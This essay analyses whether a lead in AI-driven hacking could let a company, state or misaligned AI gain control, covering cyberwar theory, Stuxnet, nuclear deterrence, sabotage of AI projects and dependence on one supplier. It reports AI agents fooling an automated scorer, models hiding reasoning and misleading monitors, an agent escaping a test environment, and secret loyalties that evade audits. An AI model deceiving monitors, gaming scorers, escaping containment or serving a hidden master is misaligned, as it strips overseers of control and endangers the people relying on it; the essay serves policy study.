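Reaching that world depends on replacing the software people already use. Ellis thinks AI could rewrite much of today's software within 18 months if it keeps improving at its current rate, but does not believe organizations could adopt the new versions that quickly. During the transition, an attacker can target any software that has not been replaced. A leader seeking control may therefore have its best opportunity before the slower organizations catch up.

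Better code would also leave other weaknesses in place. Ellis says badly chosen settings, exposed passwords and systems that give each other access with too few checks are more common than memory errors in software, easier to attack, and harder to fix at scale. The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn, and most of the summer's test incidents, relied on familiar weaknesses like these.

AI can help defenders find these weaknesses too. AISI used several leading models to look for ways an ordinary user of a shared computing system could reach other people's work and data. One model found a five-step route at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Many small organizations could afford such a search, but they would still need someone who could fix the insecure settings it found.

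## From breaking into computers to holding power

Suppose one actor is so far ahead in computer security that it can break into any networked computer and nobody can break into its own. It could read its rivals' plans, shut down their power stations and copy their AI. It would still not govern anyone, because it could not collect taxes, guard a border or make a police force obey just by breaking into computers.

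### What a break-in can achieve

Access is most useful while it stays hidden. Once a ministry notices an intruder, its staff can change passwords, disconnect machines and warn others. An attacker that wants to strike many targets at once must stay hidden in all of them while it prepares. Suppose it needs access to 50 networks, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per day of discovering it. If preparations take 60 days, it has about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected (0.999^3000). If they take 6 days, the chance is about 74 per cent.

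CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that planners have to synchronize cyber operations well in advance, and that the time this takes people often limits what the operations achieve. Better AI could shorten these preparations, and sufficiently capable AI could remove the limit.

An attacker can also cause disruption, but most of the damage does not last. Gartzke, a political scientist, expects in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that engineers would repair most damage to power grids, airports and communications quickly and at modest cost. He imagines that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 with bombs that disabled ships for only hours, days or weeks. The United States would soon have had its fleet back and a reason to fight, so the attack would have made sense only if Japan had been ready to invade the American mainland immediately. Similarly, a blackout helps an attacker most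 if its troops are ready to move before the power returns.

Stealing data has longer-lasting effects than deleting it, because a victim can restore a deleted file but cannot take back a copied one. But theft only helps a thief that can use what it steals, and a stolen AI model needs chips to run on. Stealing AI models mainly helps followers catch up and does little for the leader, whose own models are better.

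To coerce a government, an attacker has to say who it is. Gartzke points out that nobody can surrender to an anonymous attacker, and that someone who had nothing to do with an anonymous attack could still send demands after it. The victim must also believe that the attacker can do more harm and that giving in will prevent it.

Lasting rule requires people to comply day after day, which even an occupying army cannot guarantee. Gartzke notes that the British occupied Scotland for centuries with some success, but Ireland for about as long with very little lasting political effect.

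Gartzke concludes that cyber operations alone cannot conquer and can rarely coerce, and that they mostly help states that already have strong armies. If that is right, a company or a misaligned AI with no army would gain much less from winning every contest in computer security than a military power would.

### Why secret capabilities lose their value

Pimpale's distinction between capabilities that work when everyone knows about them and those that work only in secret helps explain why coercion is hard. Gartzke imagines a foreign power that can switch off a country's mobile phones or military radios. The country's leaders may think a threat to do so is a bluff, but proving the threat is real would help their engineers find the flaw. By contrast, American aircraft that could evade radar remained effective after the United States revealed them in the 1990s, because other countries were slow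 to develop countermeasures.

An actor that would lose its weapon by threatening to use it has a reason to strike instead. Japan kept its plan to attack Pearl Harbor even from its own diplomats, because the plan depended on surprise. An actor far ahead only in hacking might likewise attack without warning, leaving its victims no chance to give in first.

A large lead could weaken Gartzke's argument, which assumes that attackers cannot easily replace a capability they have revealed. Suppose each exploit shuts down a country's power grid for five days before engineers fix the flaw. An attacker with six exploits can cause 30 days of blackouts, but one that finds a new exploit every five days can keep the power off indefinitely. The second attacker can also make believable threats, because it can use one exploit as proof and still have others.

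This advantage would shrink as engineers fixed more flaws and the remaining ones became harder to find. They could also disconnect the grid's controls from outside networks and run the grid by hand, if they still had people who knew how.

### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, is the best-studied case of physical damage caused through computers. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. According to the Belfer Center brief, the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

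The attackers may still have thought the attack was worth the money. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, three months would be worth about $2.5 billion, several times what the attack probably cost. But Slayton also thinks the attack strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and led it to develop its own cyber operations. All these figures are rough, and Slayton presents the costs only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

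Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because the enrichment plant was isolated and already well protected, which made extra security cheap. Slayton replies that the case deserves study because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, and points to the blackouts that Russian cyberattacks caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

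Valeriano is right that one case cannot show what attacks usually cost. But an actor seeking control over powerful rivals would have to deal with their best-protected sites, such as missile bases and secret laboratories. The enrichment plant is more like those sites than like an ordinary office network.

### When machines supply the force

When Gartzke and Slayton wrote, an attacker who broke into an army's computers still had to send its own soldiers. If an army relies on autonomous drones, an intruder who can command them gains armed force as well as information. A hacked factory that runs without workers could be made to produce things for the intruder. With such systems, the break-in itself could supply the physical force that Gartzke thinks must follow it.

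Slayton's argument about cost would also weaken. The designers of Stuxnet needed human spies to learn how the plant worked, but a plant that AI runs must have much of that knowledge in its software, where an intruder can read it.

The owners of captured machines could still resist. Drones need charging, repairs and ammunition, and people can block deliveries, cut the power or destroy the machines. The intruder would have to capture enough machines to protect its own supplies before anyone could switch them off. That would be hard if the machines came from different makers, ran different software and had off switches that no software could override.

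Lohn expects some of AI's earliest and largest effects to be in computer security, because the work is entirely digital and developers can quickly use its results to improve training. A leader might therefore dominate computer security before armies and factories depend on machines it could capture. Until they do, Gartzke's argument remains strong against any actor without physical force of its own.

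In *Deception and Detection*, Maschmeyer (2025) doubts that automation will favour attackers at all. Maschmeyer argues that attackers need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defenders need to recognize patterns, which the models do very well. The claim about attackers looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest range does not show whether models can deceive defenders, because the range had no security team.

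### Second-strike deterrence

A leader that wants to rule nuclear-armed rivals must also deal with their weapons. Under mutually assured destruction, each side expects the other to survive a surprise attack with enough weapons to do unacceptable damage in return. This ability to retaliate is called second-strike capability, and it means neither side gains by attacking first.

Pimpale breaks this deterrence into three conditions and argues that a decisive strategic advantage would have to remove at least one of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe several ways in which AI might help:

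| What deterrence requires | How an attacker could remove it | What AI might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders able and willing to order a second strike | Kill the leaders before they can give the order | Elaborate deceptions that hide what the attacker is doing |
| Weapons that survive the first strike | Destroy or disable every missile and submarine | Ways to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers |
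| Retaliation that the attacker cares about | Build shelters or missile defences | Much better missile defences |

Some attackers would not care about retaliation. Pimpale mentions terrorists, and dictators who value neither their own lives nor those of their citizens. A misaligned AI might not care about the loss of cities either, although it would probably want to protect the power stations and computers it ran on.

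Removing a rival's weapons requires near-perfect success. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all 200 is about 13 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of disabling them all, the attacker would need a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000 per weapon. But if all the weapons depended on one command network, a single break-in might be enough. States can reduce this danger by keeping separate ways to give the launch order.

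A leader could also gain a great deal without challenging nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "subnuclear dominance" when a state has an advantage that lets it subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents remain intact. One of their examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A government might hesitate to start a nuclear war over a blackout, especially if it was unsure who had caused the blackout.

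Gartzke's case has a gap. *Correspondence*, a later exchange about the argument, quotes Lucas Kello's opposing view that cyberweapons widen the range of possible harms between war and peace. An actor that could cause such harms repeatedly might win many concessions without conquering anyone. But it would have to keep each demand small enough that its rivals preferred giving in to fighting, and they might prepare to fight after the first few demands.

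### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was once the only country with the atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon in the world, and did not turn that lead into domination. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a little over four years. The people in charge knew it would end, and in 1946 the State Department published a document warning that the American lead would shrink with time and urging the country to use its leadership before others had the bomb.

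For most of this period, the United States had few bombs and little ability to deliver them. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly, lists 2 American bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry the bombs, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare only two bombs a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days.

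Military officers doubted that even a successful attack would win a war. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet target areas in about 30 days. They expected the bombing to kill as many as 2.7 million people and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender. They thought most Soviet people would become more willing to fight and the army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe.

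Harmon and colleagues also assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. In a simulated attack in late 1948, half the bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet. If the misses followed the usual bell curve, only about 6 per cent landed within 3,000 feet. A real attack would probably have done much less damage than Harmon and colleagues predicted.

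The Soviet Union, meanwhile, had the stronger army in Europe. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilizing, while the British estimated in March 1949 that Western forces could gather about ten. American officials thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

So the United States lacked the ability to dominate the Soviet Union. Whether its leaders would have done so if they could is harder to judge, because they never had an easy victory to turn down. President Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again but said he would if necessary, and in September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use it in war. This shows that he was willing to fight if war came, but not that he was willing to conquer. Eisenhower later refused to start a preventive war, which is better evidence of restraint because the country had many more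 bombs by then.

The American nuclear monopoly did bring some influence. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that fear of the bomb helped keep Soviet leaders cautious. When they blockaded Berlin in 1948, they let Western aircraft supply the city, and they eventually lifted the blockade instead of escalating. But the study finds little direct evidence that they considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. The monopoly also did not prevent the blockade, and it gave Stalin a reason to build his own bomb faster.

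The case shows that a lead in one technology can be worth much less than it seems if the leader lacks the means to use it, but it is weaker evidence about AI that is far ahead in many fields. Atomic bombs could not help the United States design better bombers, train crews or run factories. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation, so it might help its owner overcome the kinds of shortages that held the United States back, though only as fast as factories and materials allowed.

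### Sabotaging a project before its lead is decisive

Rivals who fear that a leader will overcome these limits can try to stop it early. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state races to build an AI that would let it dominate the rest, the others are in danger whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. This gives them a reason to sabotage the project, and the leader has a reason not to race because it expects the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the main AI powers are already in this standoff, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and damage.

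They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions, starting with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next step is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on datacentres and power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities.

Even temporary damage can matter in a race. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months and did not end it, but a three-month delay would erase the lead that the best closed AI models have over the best open-weight model. Rivals would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the leader pulled ahead again.

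Several rivals are also more likely than one to stop a dangerous project. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the project, and a 70 per cent chance of stopping it once detected. One rival would then fail to stop it 51 per cent of the time, but three independent rivals would all fail only 13 per cent of the time. The benefit would be much smaller if all three looked for the same signs, because if one missed the project, the others probably would too.

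A dangerous AI project would be hard to detect. Satellite images can show a large datacentre, but not whether the computers inside are serving customers or training an AI that would give its owner a decisive lead. A better training method might require no change to the building. Rivals could miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage, and say that a zero-day in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

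Relying on zero-days is a weak point for rivals, because defensive AI is removing these vulnerabilities and the leader probably has the best defensive AI. An actor that won every contest in computer security could hide its project and keep saboteurs out of its network. Rivals who depend on hacking would have to act before the leader's security became that good.

Threats to hack a project also have the problem that Gartzke describes. MAIM requires everyone to know that rivals are ready to sabotage a dangerous project, but a rival that reveals how it would break in helps the leader block the attack. Missiles make a more believable threat because they still work when everyone knows about them, but they are much more likely to start a war.

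To limit this risk of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. They also propose building datacentres far from cities and improving cyberattacks so that missiles are less likely to be necessary. These proposals don't settle how far ahead a project must be before sabotage is justified, and the leader and its rivals have opposite interests in where that threshold is set.

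History suggests that states are selective about such attacks. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but did not go ahead. It later sabotaged Iran's programme, but covertly and against a much weaker country. A leading AI power might therefore doubt that its rivals would bomb its datacentres, particularly if it had nuclear weapons.

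The leader could also try to protect its project by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is impractical for the largest projects. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the site and adding many more chips later would be difficult. Rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction, and insiders could still damage it afterwards.

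These obstacles would matter less if the leader could spread its work over many ordinary datacentres, or if better methods let it use fewer chips. Copies of the AI stored elsewhere would also survive an attack that destroyed one site. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections could help if AI development becomes less centralized, but inspectors would then have many more places to check.

If rivals cannot reach the project, they can threaten something else the leader values, such as its other industries or its armed forces. That threat works only if the rivals' weapons can survive a first strike, so a leader that had already removed their ability to retaliate could ignore it.

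## When everyone depends on the leader for protection

A leader might gain control without attacking anyone. If only its AI can protect others' computers, banks and armies from AI attacks, the leader can decide who gets that protection and what they must do in return. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, makes this argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

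Cotra starts from the claim that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find and patch flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that is faster and subtler than today's, and police may need drones to stop murderers who use drones. Eventually, every country's armed forces would depend on AI to defend against everyone else's.

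As long as several companies' models are about equally good, a country can buy this protection from any of them. Cotra expects that to change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger capability gap. The leading company's AI could soon be so far ahead that neither ordinary institutions nor any other AI could defend against it. In Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Anthropic's Claude to protect them from Claude.

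The argument does not require the AI to be misaligned, because the company would hold the power even if its AI did exactly what the company wanted. Misalignment would add another danger. Cotra suggests that misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate to overthrow both governments, even if the AIs had different goals.

### How much it hurts to lose protection

Dependence gives the leader power only if losing its protection would hurt those who rely on it. A patch keeps working after the supplier has gone, and a defender who had removed every flaw would no longer need the AI that found them. But AI that watches a network for intruders or shoots down drones protects them only while it runs.

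Suppose a country's software gains 10 new flaws a month, and the leader's AI removes a fifth of the existing flaws each month, which keeps the total at 50. If the leader withdraws and the next-best AI removes only a twentieth, the total rises to about 55 after 19 days and 119 after a year. A threat to stop finding flaws is therefore weak at first, and the country has time to look for help elsewhere. A threat to switch off the country's air defences would be much more urgent.

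Most organizations do not yet need the best AI to be reasonably safe. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) study countries with no leading AI developer. They consider these countries' dependence more a future danger than a present one, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins, but they expect the danger to grow as models improve.

### Keeping the best model

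The leader could refuse to share its most capable AI. Cotra thinks a company with sole access to a vast superintelligent workforce might quickly develop weapons that threatened even the US military. The company would still need materials, factories and time to build them, and a government that noticed could send in the police.

Speed matters because opponents need time to organize. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* uses "escape velocity" for the point at which a company grows too fast for others to organize against it. The essay argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon did well while they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed once they slowed down. It considers a company or government much less likely to become dominant if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes a single company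 outgrowing everyone else as less likely than a country doing so, but still "strikingly plausible".

Companies already keep their strongest models to themselves, at least for a time. More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

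Mills's sources do not say how many months ahead the hidden models are, and the one rough public estimate for Anthropic's was about three weeks. Both companies have hidden models, so having them does not show that either company is far ahead of the other. The employees say the models are being held back for safety, because they have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. But outsiders have to defend themselves with weaker AI whatever the reason.

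### Setting the terms of access

A leader that shares its AI can ask for something in return. A state should be willing to give at most what the leader's protection saves it compared with the next-best option. Suppose attacks would cost the state $2 billion a year with the leader's AI and $10 billion with the second-best AI. The state would give as much as $8 billion a year, in money or concessions. If the second-best AI improved enough to cut that $10 billion to $3 billion, the leader could get at most $1 billion a year.

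The leader's bargaining power depends on how far behind the second-best supplier is, not on how badly the state needs protection. An unscrupulous leader could raise its price by making attacks worse, for example by selling its AI to the state's enemies.

Anthropic already chooses who may use its most capable security models. This gives some defenders a head start over attackers, but it also means a private company decides whose software gets the best protection first.

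On 12 June 2026, the US government took over part of that decision. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone, and some businesses had to stop mid-task.

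On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned with tighter safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. The government had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

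This is good evidence that a country can lose access within days, but weaker evidence for Cotra's fear of a company that overpowers states, because here a government forced a leading AI company to withdraw its own products. The government reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards exposed their hacking ability, so it probably wanted to keep the models from attackers, not to win concessions from allies. But a government could use the same legal power for either purpose.

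Supplying protection also gives the supplier information. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off or monitor what passes through. A ministry that sends its code to the leader's AI for checking may reveal the code's flaws to the leader. The ministry can reduce this risk by running the AI on its own computers, but only if the leader lets it have a copy.

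### Secret loyalties

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its official user but serves somebody else when it matters. It might guard a defence ministry's network well for years and then let in the chief executive of the company that trained it. Cotra compares a government relying on such AI to one staffed entirely by foreign double agents.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could make coups easier. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. AI that replaces those people removes this check. The danger exists even if the AI is openly loyal to a head of state or a chief executive, but a secret loyalty is harder to resist because people don't know about it. An AI that helps train its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

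Testing the AI's behaviour may not reveal the loyalty. If one phrase out of a billion activates it, auditors who try a million phrases at random have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. They would do better to examine how the company trained the AI. Mills's sources add that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. A model that can do this could conceal a planted loyalty as well as an unintended goal.

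The plotter would also be taking a risk. One reader of the work on AI-enabled coups pointed out that the plotter must trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not help everyone else if the attempt went ahead.

### Near-equals, governments and second suppliers

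No company now has the lead that Cotra's argument requires, since the best public models are nearly equal in capability. Cotra agrees that the leading companies are close, so the argument depends on what happens if research speeds up much more. For now, a customer unhappy with one company's terms can go to another, though a government order could cut off access to several American suppliers at once.

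A second objection is that companies have to obey states. The June order is one example. *Questioning Power* describes another dispute, in which the US government threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for firms such as China's Huawei. One commentator quoted in the paper concluded that Anthropic must accept a subservient position or the government would destroy it or remove its leaders. Another, Dean Ball, thought the threat excessive and listed milder tools, such as cancelling the company's contract. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

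Only some states clearly have the upper hand over AI developers today. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for leading AI. Other countries cannot raid a developer's offices there, and when Washington compels an American company to act, they depend on Washington instead of the company. Even the host state could lose control of the developer if its police and army came to rely on the company's AI, so it would have to set its rules before then. A government that took sole control of the best AI would also create the conditions for a coup by its own leaders.

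Customers can also use more than one supplier, and satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe had been allied with the United States for decades. Cyber defence differs from navigation because it is a contest. A slightly less accurate navigation system is still useful, but a slightly weaker defence may fail completely against the best attacker.

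Training a leading model is also becoming too expensive for most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued for five years, training one would cost between 32 and 525 times as much as it does today. They recommend combining cheaper measures, such as negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, sharing costs with neighbours and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

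Open-weight models are a useful reserve because nobody can take back a copy. But in a July 2026 test of 41 recent flaws in a browser's code engine, the open-weight Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for about 20. Its successor has since roughly matched June's best closed model on some of AISI's ranges. That makes the reserve more useful than it was in the summer, but China could stop its companies from releasing later models.

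The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how the customer combines them. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, independently of the others. If a ministry hires three and each runs a different part of its network alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 6 per cent. If all three must approve every important action, a harmful one gets through only if all three are disloyal, and the chance of that is 1 in 125,000. This protection would disappear if the leader's AI could deceive the other two, as it might with a large enough lead.

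### Selling every model the company uses

Cotra suggests a law that would require a company to sell any AI model it uses internally, so that it couldn't keep the best AI to itself. Customers could then defend themselves with the same AI the company has. They would also learn how capable it is, which outsiders cannot now judge reliably.

Attackers could also buy the model. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that their strongest models are safe to release. A company could add safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, but a public version that refuses security work is less useful to defenders. If only approved defenders could buy the full version, someone would again have to decide who qualified. A rule requiring companies to sell to anyone would also conflict with export controls like those of June.

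A company could also comply by not using a model internally until it was safe to sell. That would slow the feedback loop that Cotra fears, because the newest AI would spend less time working on its successor. The rule might therefore be better at slowing research than at supplying defenders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is an argument for restricting internal use as well.

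A company that sells its model can usually still run it with far more computing power than its customers can, so the sale would not make them equals. A large state could afford much more computing power than an ordinary customer, but a small state might have the same AI as the leader and still be unable to use it on the same scale.

### Putting the law above the company

Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Such a model would refuse to spy on a ministry for its developer. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a different loyalty into the models. This remedy addresses secret loyalties directly and does not require anyone to sell a dangerous model.

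One difficulty is deciding which country's law the model should follow. A French ministry using an American model would want it to obey French law. If an American court ordered the developer to hand over the ministry's data, the developer could not satisfy both governments.

A ruler can also change the law. Human officials sometimes refuse orders that are legal but outrageous, while AI trained to obey any valid law would carry them out. A leader who controlled the legislature and the courts would have perfectly obedient staff. Developers could also train models to respect basic constitutional limits, but judges often disagree about what those limits are.

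A third cost is that a model suspicious of its developer's instructions might resist when engineers need to retrain it to correct something it has learned wrong. The rule would need to let the company fix mistakes without letting it change whom the model serves, and someone would have to tell these two kinds of change apart.

### Who would check the company

Both of Cotra's proposals need a third party to verify that companies comply. METR's October assessment of Anthropic tests how well that works now. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when those conclusions depended significantly on evidence readers could not see. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement.

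That may be acceptable if the evaluator is competent and sees everything. But METR was assessing how much AI speeds up research, and showing that nobody has planted a loyalty in a model is much harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

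As long as such access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. A law would remove the company's choice, but evaluators would still need AI to help them inspect very capable models, and the best AI for that job might belong to the company they were inspecting.

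### Keeping developers level

If several developers always had equally capable AI, customers could switch between them and each developer could check the others. OpenAI favours something like this in principle. Its *Built for broad benefit* says a future with widely distributed power is safer, and its *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent concentrated power.

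One of the two problems Cotra sees with making it a policy is that a closer race leaves developers less time to make their AI safe. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months on safety and still be ahead, but one with a two-week lead loses first place if it stops for a month. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a test environment.

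The other problem is that nobody knows how to keep companies level. A government could limit the leader's chips or make it share its methods, but would first have to know which company was ahead and by how much. Sharing methods would mean giving rivals the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Spies would also have more companies to steal the methods from.

### Agreed limits on capability

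A common limit could let followers catch up without making the leader race. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

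As a shared measure, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Pretraining loss, the other common measure, is the logarithm of perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

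Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Four older OpenAI models show how much that can be. The capability scores come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3:

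| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warns that developers could raise a model's perplexity without making the model worse. For example, a developer could double it by halving the probability the model gives to every real word and assigning the rest to gibberish. The remaining drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and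 how much they speed up AI research.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they don't justify rejecting limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise similar problems but still favour a perplexity limit, because it would gain time and developers could improve the rules later. They want technical auditors to look for cheating and a reasonable third party to settle disputes. Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the rules or where the first limit should be.

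For the question of power, the limit's most useful effect is that it would let followers catch up. A follower three months behind would reach the limit about three months after the leader, and the two would then be level until the limit rose. The leader would not need to share its methods, and neither company would gain by rushing.

But developers could keep finding better training methods while they waited. Larsen and colleagues warn that spies could steal this progress, or that a company could break the agreement and use it all at once. If a company stored up a year of progress at the pace METR measured in November, its model's time horizon could suddenly become about ten times as long (2^(12/3.6)). Its lead would be largest over those who had obeyed the spirit of the agreement by not looking for better methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on training methods,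 although this is harder to observe than a large training run.

The limit would also have to cover nearly every developer close behind. If only the closed developers agreed to stop, the Chinese developer of the best open-weight model would match their public models after about three months at its current pace. After six months it would be about three months ahead, so the limit would have created the kind of dangerous lead it was meant to prevent.
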